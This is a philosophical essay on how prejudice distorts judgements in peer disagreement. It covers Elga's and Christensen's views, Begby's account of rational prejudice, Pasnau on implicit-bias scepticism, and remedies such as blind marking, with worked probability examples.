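He prefers B because of cases like a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so. This man disputes so many of your beliefs that, if you set them all aside, you have almost nothing left to show that you are the better judge. A would then require you to give up much of what you believe, while B lets you keep your beliefs because you have no good reason to think that he is your equal either.

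B is a problem in cases of prejudice because it lets people benefit from their ignorance. A man who knows almost nothing about the woman he is arguing with has little reason to think her either his equal or his inferior. A would require him to move towards her view, but B lets him keep most of his confidence. Prejudiced people sometimes keep themselves ignorant, as Maitra's David did by avoiding his Black neighbours. One remedy would be to count the evidence that the man could easily have obtained. A strict internalist can't accept this, because people can't discover by reflection evidence they have never collected.

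Prejudice can also affect how people respond to repeated disagreement. Christensen imagines a graduate student in meteorology who disagrees with a stranger about one claim and should become much less confident of it. If they then disagree about two dozen unrelated claims, one of them is probably hopeless at the subject. The student has better reason to trust himself, so he may conclude that it is the stranger. This doesn't violate independence, because he relies on how often they disagree rather than on who is right about any particular claim.

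The argument is sound, but it depends on how common the student thinks hopeless people are. Christensen illustrates it with almanacs, and his figures show how much this matters. Suppose that good meteorologists are right about 98 per cent of yes/no questions and hopeless ones about 1 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that the student is sure he is a good one. If he thinks that 1 per cent of strangers are hopeless, a single disagreement with a stranger should raise his estimate that this one is hopeless to 20 per cent. If he thinks that 10 per cent of women are hopeless, a single disagreement with a woman should raise his estimate for her to 73 per cent. The same correct calculation therefore leads him to give a man the benefit of the doubt and to dismiss a woman after one disagreement.

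### Demoting people for their other views

Elga allows people to rank an opponent low for a reason that can protect a prejudice without being one. One objection to the equal weight view is that it would make people suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, since they have clever, well-informed friends on both sides. Elga replies that people seldom regard such opponents as peers.

His example is Ann, who disagrees with a friend about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have already discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks her friend was wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects her friend to be wrong about it, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to treat the two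 opinions equally.

One might object that Ann is assuming she is right about the related questions, which her friend also disputes, and that she should treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement. Elga replies that if Ann set aside so much of her moral and political outlook, there would be no fact about how good a judge she took her friend to be, so the equal weight view would not apply. Christensen doubts this, since Ann would still know that her friend is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to revise a belief weakens gradually as the area of dispute widens.

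Ann ranks her friend low because of what the friend has said, not because of who she is. But someone who is already prejudiced can use the same method to defend the prejudice. Suppose a man thinks that women exaggerate how much discrimination they face. He and a new female colleague compare their answers to five yes/no questions about how their workplace treats women, and they disagree on four. Before the comparison, he thought she was equally likely to be a good judge, who answers such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, or to do no better than chance. If he is certain of his own answers, he must conclude that she got four wrong, and his probability that she is a good judge falls to about 4 per cent. But if all his answers are wrong, she got four right, and his probability should have risen to about 72 per cent.

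His mistake is to judge her answers by whether they match his own. The people who could correct his view of discrimination are likely to disagree with him about many related questions, so he will rank them lowest. The Dutch dispute about racism could easily develop this way, even if everyone began with an open mind about everyone else.

Elga limits the harm his view can do in two ways. He thinks people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, since his view concerns only how much weight to give the bare fact that someone disagrees. He also thinks that people who differ only a little on related questions should often revise their views substantially, more than most people do. His argument does not support guessing a woman's views from her race or gender and judging her less reliable before she has spoken. But someone who does this may well think he is doing what Ann did.

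### When the evidence itself is skewed

In the cases so far, the prejudiced person had either no evidence for his ranking or evidence he should have handled better. In *Prejudiced Belief* (Cardiff University, 2021), the philosopher Endre Begby argues that some people hold prejudiced beliefs because their evidence supports them. He explains that people often learn prejudices from their families and schools, and that what trusted sources say is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence. These beliefs may be false, but most past scientific theories were false too, and scientists could still be justified in accepting them.

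Begby extends this argument to Solomon, who believes that women can't think abstractly. On Fricker's account, this belief becomes an irrational prejudice if Solomon keeps it after meeting women who can. Vinten (2025) explains in *On Prejudice* that Begby disagrees because he takes the belief to be a generic, a generalisation that doesn't specify how many members of a group it covers. "Mosquitoes spread the West Nile virus" is true, although most mosquitoes don't carry it. Similarly, Solomon could meet several brilliant women and reasonably go on thinking that women in general are worse at abstract thought. Begby accepts that enough such meetings should eventually change Solomon's mind.

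Evidence can be skewed even if every report is accurate. Saint-Croix's *Evidence in a Non-Ideal World* describes research comparing Los Angeles crime reporting with police records, which found that the media over-represented Black and Hispanic people as perpetrators and somewhat under-represented White people. Other researchers found that television news showed Black suspects in mugshots much more often than White suspects. Together, such reports make one false generalisation easier to believe than another. Saint-Croix calls it "evidential oppression" when the available evidence disproportionately fits an oppressive ideology about a group.

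Saint-Croix compares the result to philosophical scepticism, the worry that a demon might be feeding you false experiences. In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin keeps landing heads. Suppose that Guildenstern has secretly altered Rosencrantz's perception so that Rosencrantz sees heads however the coin lands. Rosencrantz reasons well when he concludes that the coin is biased, but his evidence on this one subject no longer leads to the truth. Saint-Croix calls a limited area of deception like this a "skeptical pothole". Someone in a pothole about a slandered group could in principle find the truth, but probably won't, because he has little time and no reason to suspect anything.

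On many internalist theories, this person's racist beliefs are justified. But Saint-Croix thinks the racist has a worse excuse than the demon's victim, who could not have done better. A "rational racist" could have sought other evidence or interpreted his evidence differently. Derek Black, once a leading white nationalist, accepted an acquaintance's invitation to weekly Shabbat dinners, kept going, and abandoned the ideology over several years. On the usual internalist theories, Black would have been just as justified in refusing the invitation and staying a racist.

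Saint-Croix responds by adding a duty, "self-stewardship", to check whether one's ways of forming beliefs suit one's surroundings. The view remains internalist, unlike Miragoli and Simion's rule, because people can meet the duty without finding the truth. An awkward consequence, which Saint-Croix accepts, is that someone who opposes racism merely because everyone around her does is less justified than she might have thought.

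Vinten attacks Begby's defence of Solomon more directly, drawing on M. Giulia Napolitano's distinction between two kinds of generics. "American barns are red" is about how common a feature is, and barns of other colours count against it. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is about what sea turtles are like by nature, and remains true although many die young. Napolitano argues that prejudices belong to the second kind. The claim that women are by nature worse at abstract thought is a prejudice, but "Women earn less than men" isn't.

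This gives Solomon more evidence against his belief than Begby suggests. At university, he will learn that many disciplines excluded women, which explains why his library had no books by them. He will also meet able women and find nothing unusual about them that would explain why they are exceptions to the supposed rule. Both kinds of evidence count against a natural difference between men and women, so he should give up his belief sooner. Napolitano admits that this doesn't prove that prejudice can never be rational. Vinten adds that some prejudices aren't generics, such as the assumption in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that all Black people lie, which a single honest Black person would refute.

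Vinten also objects to Begby's definition of a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group. Thomas Kelly compares two people's attitudes to the claim that men are more violent than women. One accepts it on solid evidence, while the other rejects it despite the evidence because he wants there to be no such difference. On Begby's definition, the first person is prejudiced and the second isn't, which is the reverse of what most people would say.

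The objection is good, but it settles only what to call Solomon's belief. Begby's substantive point still holds, because a false belief that fits Solomon's evidence can lead him to rank a woman too low without any fault in his reasoning.

It will seldom do so for long if he is actually arguing with her. Begby's argument about generics protects a belief about women in general, whereas in a disagreement Solomon has to rank one particular woman. Suppose he thinks that only one woman in ten is capable of abstract thought. A fellow student then shows him a sound proof of her own, which 80 per cent of capable people could produce but only 5 per cent of the others. The probability that she is capable should rise from 10 per cent to

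(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

His belief about women may hardly change, but it no longer gives him a good reason to dismiss *her*. The same applies to the male scientists. Even if years of skewed evidence had made them doubt women's ability, they would still have had a published study to consider.

Skewed evidence is a better excuse when the person being judged has no chance to show what she knows, as when an employer rejects a woman's application unread. Begby denies that this excuse weakens her complaint, since whether she has suffered discrimination depends on her rights, not on what the employer was in a position to know. He may owe her compensation even if he isn't to blame, and she needn't prove that he is a bad person to claim it. This view fits badly with defining status injustice by the available evidence, because on that definition a woman suffers no status injustice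 if nobody had any evidence to rank her higher. She could still have a claim against the institutions that skewed the evidence, or against whoever benefited from the mistake.

### Which idealizations fail

Begby's book and Saint-Croix's paper are both works of non-ideal epistemology. The distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory comes from political philosophy, where Charles Mills criticised John Rawls and his followers for describing perfectly just societies and neglecting actual injustice. Mills accepted that every theory leaves things out but, according to McKenna and Dunne, he objected to theories that treat the actual world as a simple deviation from the ideal, not worth studying in its own right. He identified four kinds of idealization that do this. Robin McKenna applies them to theories of knowledge, and all four have counterparts in the debate about peers.

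| What the theory idealizes | Assumption in the peer debate | How it fails under prejudice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and their power over one another | Either party can disagree as freely as the other | The party with less power may pay for disagreeing, or keep quiet |
| Human psychology | Each party already knows that the other is a peer | A stereotype affects the rating before either gives a reason |
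| Social institutions | Grades, posts and track records measure competence fairly | Biased teachers or employers helped to produce the record |
| The surrounding evidence | What people generally believe about a group is a safe guide | News and schooling make false stereotypes look well supported |

The second assumption is the most harmful in the scientists' case, because it rules out their mistake from the start. The fourth is the most harmful in Solomon's, since he could have perfect psychology and still rank women too low. Other idealizations don't affect the argument, which would be the same if, for example, the scientists weren't equally rested or there were three groups instead of two.

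Philosophers' choice of examples has made the second assumption harder to notice. *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2020) discusses Peter van Inwagen's explanation of his disagreement with David Lewis about free will. Van Inwagen knows that Lewis was brilliant and had seen all the arguments, so he suspects that he has some evidence he can't communicate. A more ordinary explanation is that one of them was biased or slightly less thorough on this question, but philosophers are too polite to say so in print about a colleague. The paper contrasts this with the case of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who knew far more about biochemistry than most people but was wrong about large doses of vitamin C, and nobody finds it mysterious that such an expert could be biased on one topic.

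Christensen gives the standard defence, that simple cases should come first, and some philosophers have gone on to messier ones. According to Syndicate, Matheson treats idealized disagreements first and then everyday ones, where it is hard to tell who is better placed. Simple cases have also produced useful results. Without them, there might be no independence principle, and Christensen's demand that evidence support the ranking is what counts against the male scientists.

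The defence works for only one of Elga's two questions. *Non-Ideal Epistemology and Vices of Attention* (Levy 2024) compares philosophical theories to scientific models, which are all wrong in some respects but can be good enough for a particular purpose. The restaurant bill is a good model of how far to revise your belief once you know how reliable the other person is. It doesn't help with how to rate her reliability, because the example gives the rating in advance. Adding a prejudiced diner therefore complicates the case and also raises a question that the simple case can't test.

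According to Levy, McKenna accepts that philosophers may study simple cases but complains that too many study only these, and that some then give advice that would suit a much fairer world. The usual advice to defer to superiors, for example, is good only when people rank one another correctly.

Simion criticises the peer debate but defends ideal epistemology against McKenna. She thinks philosophers should study how people *ought* to form beliefs and leave how they actually do so to psychologists and sociologists, whose findings matter because nobody ought to do what they can't. This division of labour is reasonable for many questions but hard to maintain for prejudice. A philosopher can't say whether Solomon ought to change his mind without knowing what he has heard, from whom, and what he could easily have checked, and these are facts that Simion would leave to others.

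## What someone who may be prejudiced should do

Solomon doesn't know that his evidence about women is skewed. Other people know that listeners often underrate members of certain groups and suspect that they do so themselves, but they can't tell when or by how much. In *Scepticism and Implicit Bias* (2013), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that this suspicion should trouble them a great deal.

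### How far the doubt reaches

In *A Dilemma for Saulish Skepticism*, Samuel Director reconstructs Saul's argument. She begins with research on implicit bias, such as findings that people judge identical CVs differently depending on the race they infer from the name. She infers that people probably make errors whenever they assess a claim, argument or question from someone whose social group they can recognise. People learn most of what they know from others, so past errors will have shaped their beliefs on many subjects, and nobody can tell which. Techniques for reducing bias may improve future judgements, but they don't show which beliefs it has already distorted. Saul concludes that "we really should not trust ourselves as inquirers".

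Director objects that Saul's argument defeats itself. Saul learned about implicit bias by reading psychologists and trusting what they reported. If nobody can rely on the faculties she used, nobody can rely on her evidence. If she claims less, he thinks, her conclusion is no longer a form of scepticism. The objection works against the most sweeping reading of her argument, but a narrower doubt could still matter.

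In *Bias and interpersonal skepticism*, Pasnau (2020) defends a weaker version. It requires only a well-founded fear that such biases are common, so much of the dispute about implicit bias doesn't affect it. It covers direct judgements about other people, not what is learned through them. It also assumes that the errors are usually small, so it casts doubt only on contested comparisons, in which two or more people compete for someone's good opinion. For example, a committee that has to pick 20 students from 200 applicants can be sure that its favourite is better than the weakest candidate, but a slight bias could easily decide who comes twentieth and who comes twenty-first.

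The committee could follow a fair procedure and act on the resulting ranking without believing or claiming that it is correct. Pasnau thinks this is often fine for decisions but doesn't work when the people involved have close relationships afterwards. A professor can tell a rejected applicant that admissions are partly random, but can hardly tell a student who is upset about his paper that grading is too. A string quartet that has chosen a violinist from about fifty candidates needs to believe in its choice. The need for belief seems weaker than he suggests, because the quartet can believe wholeheartedly that its new violinist plays superbly without believing that none of the others would have been better.

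### The paper marked 89

If people can neither trust their judgements nor do without them, perhaps they should correct them. Pasnau discusses an example that Daniel Kelly and Erica Roedder published in 2008. A white professor reads a Black student's paper and is inclined to give it 89 out of 100, but he knows that racial bias may have lowered the mark. Kelly and Roedder think he should consider giving it 90 or 91, and they compare his situation to a visual illusion. Someone who learns that people underestimate the size of circles on a hatched background should judge such a circle to be slightly larger than it looks. On their view, the professor is trying to give the most accurate mark, not doing the student a favour.

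Pasnau replies that anyone can measure a circle, but the professor has no good way to find out how much bias affected this mark. If he adds two points instead of one, he doubles his estimate of his own bias, and a single point may turn a B into an A. He may also have unknowingly corrected for bias already when he settled on 89.

But not knowing the size of a bias isn't in itself a reason to leave the mark alone. Suppose the professor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he was unbiased and the paper deserves 89, a 40 per cent chance that bias lowered the mark by two points and it deserves 91, and a 20 per cent chance that he has already overcorrected and it deserves 88. His best estimate is the weighted average, 89.6. The table shows how far each mark would be from the deserved one, and the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

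| Mark given | Error if he was unbiased | Error if bias cost two points | Error if he had overcorrected | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 1.8 |
| 90 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 1.6 |
| 91 | +2 | 0 | +3 | 3.4 |

On these figures, adding one point helps a little, but adding two is worse than adding nothing. Most of the expected error remains whatever he does. The best correction would be different for a professor with different suspicions, and for some it would be zero or negative. The direction of a bias isn't always obvious. In many of the experiments on identical applications, assessors favoured women, so adding credit to women's applications would have increased that bias.

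Pasnau also thinks that a correction is doubtful even if it improves accuracy, because it relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Everything the professor noticed about this paper supports a grade of 89, and he can explain why it is weaker than another that got 91. The evidence of bias is statistical and isn't about this paper or him in particular. Courts and ordinary people often give such evidence less weight than its accuracy seems to deserve. If someone is accused of sneaking into a concert, the testimony of an eyewitness who is 90 per cent reliable is strong evidence against him, but the fact alone that only 10 per cent of the audience bought tickets is not. Similarly, a professor may suspect plagiarism because of how an essay reads, but should not suspect it because its author belongs to a fraternity where cheating is common.

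The comparison with the fraternity is misleading. The fraternity statistics are about the student, and relying on them holds other people's conduct against him, whereas the statistics on racial bias are about people who mark papers. They resemble the 50 per cent chance that Christensen has taken a drug that ruins his algebra, which should lower his confidence even though it is also a statistic. But correcting for bias does make the student's mark depend on his race, even though the correction is meant to remove the effect of race. Where places are limited, someone else may also lose a place because of it. Pasnau sees a special moral risk in downgrading a rival candidate for such a reason, however good the intention.

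He is more favourable to using the statistics to decide where to look again. The professor could reread the paper, ask a colleague to mark it, compare it directly with a similar one, or mark the whole class against a fixed template. Hiding the names would be better still. The professor could also mark the same papers with and without names to measure his bias, but a single teacher will seldom have enough papers to detect a small bias this way, though a university might. Suppose he does this with 30 papers by Black students, and his mark for any one paper varies between readings with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average difference between his two sets of marks would then have a standard error of about 1 point, so he couldn't reliably distinguish a one-point bias from chance.

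### Comparing oneself with an opponent

Unlike the professor, who isn't competing with his student, someone in a disagreement is comparing himself with the other person, so a tendency to favour himself may add to any prejudice. Pasnau argues that the problem is otherwise the same. A scholar who disagrees with a peer has looked at the arguments and still finds his own better, but he also has to consider that, over many disagreements, neither of two peers is right more often. Pasnau suggests that this conflict is why philosophers can't agree on how far to conciliate. He finds the same conflict within a single person who comes across his old lecture notes, written when he was keener and more careful. That person may know that the notes are probably more reliable than his present view and still trust how things strike him now.

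The example of the two archivists shows how a correction would work. If Alan rates his own reliability at 0.8 and Beth's at 0.7, he gives his own answer a credence of 0.63 when they disagree. Suppose he then suspects that the gap comes from a prejudice about women. If he were sure, he would treat her as a peer and give each answer 0.50. If he thinks there is an even chance that it does, her expected reliability is 0.75 and he gives his own answer about 0.57. As with the paper, he can make a partial correction without knowing the true figure.

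But Alan can easily correct twice for the same bias. Evidence that men tend to rank themselves above equally able women doesn't show whether they overrate themselves or underrate the women. If Alan both lowers his rating to 0.7 and raises Beth's to 0.8, his credence in his answer drops to about 0.37, and he defers to someone who is only his equal.

### Adam's vote

The errors in these examples are small, but Pasnau describes a case in which they may be very large. A university department is about to vote on whether to hire a man. One member, Marie, has raised concerns about his past conduct with women, and another, Tony, vouches for his character. Pasnau models her on Marie de Gournay, who complained in 1595 that any man could dismiss a woman's argument with a smile or a nod. Their colleague Adam feels no bias towards either of them and listens carefully, but he finds Tony much more plausible.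 He finds it bizarre that anyone with a PhD would behave as Marie suggests, and he thinks he has seen how false rumours spread. He has also attended a training session on implicit bias. If he votes against the candidate merely because people like him tend to side with people like Tony, he may do the candidate an injustice.

What Adam finds plausible depends on whom he has believed in the past. Suppose he has heard ten independent complaints from women, each of which should have doubled his odds that such conduct is common. If he multiplied the odds by only 1.5 each time, they are now about 18 times too low, although he never made a large mistake. It will also seem to him that Marie has complained too readily before. More evidence may not help, because he will interpret it in the same way. He also can't simply adopt Marie's view of all such matters, since other women will disagree with her.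 Pasnau thinks Adam can vote without making up his mind, but can't go on working well with his colleagues while he doubts everything he thinks about them.

This is too pessimistic about what Adam can find out. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on whether he trusts men more than women. A man who mistreats women in private may behave well in front of Tony. If Tony would vouch for the candidate 90 per cent of the time when the concerns are false and 70 per cent of the time when they are true, his word favours the candidate by only 9 to 7. Adam can also ask how Marie learned of the conduct and whether the candidate's previous department received complaints. He could propose postponing the vote until someone has checked.

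Much of Adam's doubt is also about what Marie says rather than about Marie herself. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, argues that this distinction matters for anyone trying to be fairer. He imagines a juror at Tom Robinson's trial who has completely overcome his distrust of Black speakers but still holds racist beliefs about how Black men and white women behave. Robinson says that a white woman tried to kiss him and he ran, and the juror votes to convict because that story still strikes him as absurd. Similarly, Adam could come to see Marie as more reliable and still reject her account because he has a false picture of academic life.

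Lowe traces both kinds of prejudice to ideology, which he defines as a system of ideas and attitudes about how society should be structured. A false ideology is hard to correct because it leads people to distrust those best able to refute it. He therefore wants people to examine the ideology as well as their own reactions to speakers, and takes encouragement from the American abolitionists, who persuaded more white readers to take accounts of slavery seriously. He only sketches how to do this. Adam could sensibly start by finding out how common such conduct is in universities, which he can do without ranking Marie against Tony.

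### The virtue of testimonial justice

Fricker's remedy is a trained habit of listening, which Carmona (2022) explains in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*. A hearer who has the virtue of testimonial justice notices when prejudice may have lowered the credibility he gives a speaker, and raises it to what it would otherwise have been. If he can't tell how much to add, he can make his judgement more tentative, suspend it, or look for more evidence. A few people may have no prejudices to correct. The rest begin by reflecting deliberately, and correcting for familiar prejudices can become second nature.

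Benjamin Sherman (2016), in *There's No Justice*, argues that pursuing this virtue is not the solution. Sherman's main worry, as Alfano (2015) explains in *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, is that people always think the credibility they give others is about right, because if they thought it too low they would already have raised it. Someone who resolves to correct for prejudice therefore won't notice when to do so, or know how much to correct. He can't rely on role models either, since he will admire people who seem reasonable to him, and they probably share his prejudices. Alfano adds that people usually adjust their first estimates too little.

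Sherman is right about single judgements but less so about many judgements taken together. A teacher can think each of his marks fair and still accept, after comparing them with blind marks, that they are too low for one group. Adjusting too little isn't a serious problem either. In the paper's example, the best correction was 0.6 points, and adding any amount under 1.2 would have lowered the expected error. The difficulty is knowing when to correct and in which direction.

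Alfano accepts much of the criticism and suggests getting help from outside. He proposes using a negative role model, someone you admire and resemble who has a fault you are prone to. Asking "What mistake would my dad make?" may be more useful than trying to imitate a saint. He also cites research in which having a friend point out possible bias helped. Because constant self-monitoring is exhausting, he recommends choosing or redesigning your surroundings so that prejudice has less chance to operate.

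Carmona thinks the hearer should talk more with the person he is judging. In her example, Magan teaches physics and has the impression that Neetu, the only girl in the class, doesn't understand her team's project as a whole. Before deciding whether to give her a lower mark than the others, he asks her a question that only someone who understood the whole project could answer. She answers it well, and from then on he questions every member of every team. Magan can do this without suspecting that he is prejudiced, perhaps just because he likes to be able to justify his marks.

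This works well in physics, where a teacher can recognise a correct answer even from someone he underrates. It would work less well for Adam, who would judge Marie's explanations by the same sense of what is plausible. Carmona also describes a problem that Fricker's virtue doesn't cover. The men around Marge agree to keep the sordid facts about Dickie's life from her because they assume she needs to be protected from them. Someone who withholds evidence from a woman because he thinks she can't use it may make her the less informed judge he took her for. He should therefore check what he has told her before he ranks her as a judge.

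Patrick Bondy proposes that, to avoid argumentative injustice, listeners also correct the scores they give to arguments. Listeners can check for themselves whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and if it doesn't, a higher score won't change that. Correction makes more sense for judgments they can't check so directly, such as how plausible they find a premise or how heavily they weigh one consideration against another.

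*Can the Demands of Justice Always Be Reconciled* (2021) argues that in some possible cases of testimonial injustice, nobody could satisfy both the demands of justice and the norms for good belief. A listener might be in this position if his evidence, though misleading, supports a low opinion of a speaker, and justice requires him to give her more credibility than that evidence supports.

### Whether a change of credence is enough

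Alan could make all these corrections, raising Beth's rating and moving his credence to 0.50, without ever discussing the letter with her. Marušić and White (2023) argue in *Disagreement and alienation* that he would still owe it to her to address her reasons, because people who are trying to answer a question together are answerable to one another for what they think.

Marušić and White give the example of a jewel theft. You think the butler did it, and your fellow investigator thinks it was the nephew. If she treats your opinion as evidence, she is using you as another clue, like the footprints in the garden. Your own reason for thinking the butler is guilty isn't that you believe it, so your belief is not a reason the two of you could share. Marušić and White conclude that in a shared inquiry only the original evidence should determine how confident people are. The disagreement still matters,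 because it means the inquiry isn't finished. The two of you should reconsider the evidence together and not draw a conclusion in the meantime. Marušić and White compare this to waiting for a biopsy result. Knowing that a result is coming doesn't tell you whether a growth is benign, but it is a good reason not to make up your mind yet.

They think this answerability extends beyond joint projects. If someone responds to a speaker's talk by saying that it is probably true because she said it, he has flattered her without engaging with her argument. Recalibration can have the same fault. A man who adds ten per cent to a woman's credibility because of her gender may end up with a more accurate credence, but he hasn't considered what she said.

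Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without Command* that the reasons to conciliate are purely evidential. They are replying to Fabienne Peter, who grounds the duty to conciliate in peers' accountability to each other, but their arguments are also relevant to the case of the jewels. People sometimes have reason to revise a belief because of a peer who is absent and can't hold them to account. They should also revise it if they learn that they may have taken a drug that impairs their reasoning, and accountability can't explain why. Evidence can explain all these cases.

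That is a good reason to keep treating disagreement as evidence, and prejudice is another. If Alan considers only Beth's reasons, he has to judge how good they are, and his bias may affect that judgement too. He needs evidence about his own reliability to know that his first impression of her argument is suspect. But that evidence can't replace a reply to her argument. It gives him a reason to reread the argument and tell her exactly where he thinks it fails, which also gives her a chance to show him that it doesn't. He can still change his credence if they run out of arguments. If Beth is busy or tired of explaining herself, he can do most of this alone.

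### Institutions and the evidence on remedies

Even an unprejudiced listener can underrate someone because unjust schooling has held back the rest of his group, as Simon underrated Arthur, the self-taught bookkeeper. Elizabeth Anderson argues that epistemic justice should be a virtue of social institutions. Pasnau cites her and Sally Haslanger to show that large-scale social structures can cause epistemic injustice without individual prejudice. Some critics on the political left say that talk of implicit bias distracts people from these structures. Saul (2019) rejects that charge in *(How) should we tell implicit bias stories?*. Reducing individual bias needn't compete with reforming institutions, since individuals run the schools and committees that would have to change.

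Gerken tentatively proposes some changes for communities. He thinks many disagreements do damage because nobody can see whether the parties are peers, so he wants this to be more transparent. Societies can label experts properly, and experts can say when they are speaking outside their field. People can show the evidence behind their views, as scientists do when they publish their methods. Communities can keep some forums, such as scientific journals, for experts only, while leaving everyone free to speak elsewhere. He also favours a culture in which people give reasons when they disagree, but worries that constant demands for reasons could weaken trust.

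Labels are a better guide than stereotypes, provided that institutions award them fairly. If biased teachers and employers decide who gets degrees and posts, labels will make their mistakes look official. Expert forums can have the same problem, since, as Gerken allows, they may reflect an unfair distribution of education and information.

Hiding identities tackles the problem earlier. Experiments that send out identical applications under different names give a rough idea of what anonymous review would change, because assessors who saw no names would have to treat the applications alike. In most recent experiments on academic posts, anonymous review would have removed an advantage for women, so a university that hid names to hire more women might hire fewer. The evidence from the North Carolina schools, where some teachers underrated Black pupils, gives clearer support for blind marking.

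Anonymity has limits even where the bias is known. It doesn't correct a CV that already reflects years of unfair marks, and it is rarely possible in a conversation. It can also hide relevant facts. If Adam's department had asked for unsigned statements about the candidate, nobody could have told which colleagues were in a position to know.

For face-to-face groups, experiments support appointing women as leaders and, less clearly, telling members that no one person has all the abilities a task needs. But these results concern who had influence and don't show that the groups reached better answers. In Coffman's quiz, many people kept correct answers to themselves, so a group could also ask every member to write down an answer before anyone speaks. The group might still side with the wrong person, but it would at least know who disagreed.

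Training individuals has some support too. Alfano cites a 2012 longitudinal study by Patricia Devine and colleagues in which several techniques showed promise for reducing implicit bias, including noticing and replacing a stereotyped response, thinking of people who don't fit the stereotype, imagining another person's point of view, and seeking out specific information about individuals. However, measures of implicit bias predict discrimination poorly, so better scores are weak evidence that someone will judge an opponent more fairly. A stronger test would be whether the gap between named and blind marks had narrowed after the training.

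## What someone who is underestimated should do

Marie, the colleague who raised concerns about the job candidate, risks trusting herself too little, whereas Adam has to ask whether he trusts himself too much. She thinks she is right, but Tony contradicts her and others seem to find him persuasive. If disagreement is evidence of error, each person who disagrees gives her a reason to doubt herself, and the more prejudiced her department is, the more such reasons she has. By the Argument from Self-Doubt, her belief then loses warrant even though she formed it well, so prejudice alone could apparently oblige people to give up what they know.

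### Marie's doubts about herself

Pasnau supposes that years of dismissal have left Marie too unsure of her own judgement. She has noticed this and thinks she should be more confident than she feels. But she doesn't know how much more, and if she overdoes it, her colleagues may take her even less seriously. Even if she knew how much she usually underrates her judgement, she would still have to decide whether she is doing so today. Tony sounds certain, and she feels somewhat unsure about the candidate. Her doubt may come from how people have treated her, or her evidence may really be thin. She doesn't want to be unjust to the candidate or to herself.

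Not knowing the size of an error is no reason to leave it uncorrected, as with the professor's marks. Suppose Marie rates her own reliability at 0.7 and Tony's at 0.8, so she gives her own answer a credence of 0.37. If she thinks her reliability is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.8, her best estimate is 0.75, and her credence should rise to 0.43.

She can also ask why she doubts herself today. She could ask how convinced she would be if a colleague had brought her the same evidence. She could also reread what she wrote before the meeting, since Pasnau thinks people in her position tend to give too much weight to others' views and neglect their own best earlier judgements. If she was sure on Monday and nobody has produced new evidence since, Tony's manner has probably changed her mind. Her career is a less useful guide because, as Pasnau points out, anyone can wonder whether a good or bad result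 came from bias or from someone's attempt to correct for it.

### Discounting prejudiced opponents

Marie might reply that her colleagues' dissent is weak evidence, because they would have rejected her concerns anyway. This reasoning is sound if she is right about them. Someone's rejection of a claim is evidence against it only to the extent that he is more likely to reject it when it is false than when it is true. Suppose Marie's credence that the candidate mistreated women is 0.80. The table shows how one colleague's response should change that credence.

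| Colleague | Rejects the claim if it is true | Rejects the claim if it is false | Her credence if he rejects it | Her credence if he accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Prejudiced | 80% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Five prejudiced colleagues who judged independently would lower her confidence only to 0.69, so together they should worry her less than one fair colleague would. If they are just following Tony, they should worry her even less. As the last row shows, she doesn't need to be certain that someone is prejudiced to discount his view a little. But discounting his view only removes a reason for doubt. It doesn't add support for her belief, and she still has to answer a prejudiced colleague's arguments.

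Anyone who dislikes contradiction can abuse this reasoning. If a man with the same credence of 0.80 assumes that each of his colleagues is 90 per cent likely to be prejudiced against him, one rejection lowers his credence only to 0.77. He may also treat the rejection itself as evidence of prejudice. If he starts out thinking a colleague is 50 per cent likely to be prejudiced, and uses his credence of 0.80 to interpret the rejection, that probability rises to 72 per cent. After enough disputes, he will be convinced that all his colleagues are prejudiced against him.

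Christensen's independence principle rules this out, because the man is using his confidence in the disputed claim to judge the people who dispute it. If he sets that confidence aside and treats the claim as equally likely to be true or false, the chance of prejudice rises only to 63 per cent. It still rises, because prejudiced people reject more of what he tells them whether or not it is true.

So Marie needs evidence from outside this dispute. She can ask whether the same colleagues took similar concerns seriously when a man raised them, whether they dismissed hers before hearing the details, and how they treated other women whose complaints later proved correct. General research on gender isn't enough, because it doesn't show how these particular colleagues judge.

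### When the dispute is about prejudice

Independent evidence is harder to find when people disagree about whether prejudice is present at all. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs, though she can't point to anything he did. In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour.

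Unlike Nour, Charles faces disagreement. He is a new fellow of an Oxford college and comes from a working-class family. One fellow expresses surprise that he is so well spoken, others sing the Eton boating song around him in a pub, and he hears that they call him "Chavvy Charles". He reports this to the Master of the college, whom he trusts and who also has a working-class background. The Master tells him that it is all harmless fun and suggests that Charles's background has made him oversensitive. Charles doesn't believe him, though he can't explain why the Master would be wrong. Srinivasan stipulates that Charles is good at detecting classism and that the Master has absorbed the outlook of the people around him.

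Srinivasan thinks it is intuitively clear that Nour's and Charles's beliefs are justified and amount to knowledge. Externalism can explain this because both form their beliefs in reliable ways, whether or not they can tell that those ways are reliable. Miragoli and Simion used externalism to criticise the prejudiced party, while Srinivasan uses it to defend the person facing the prejudice.

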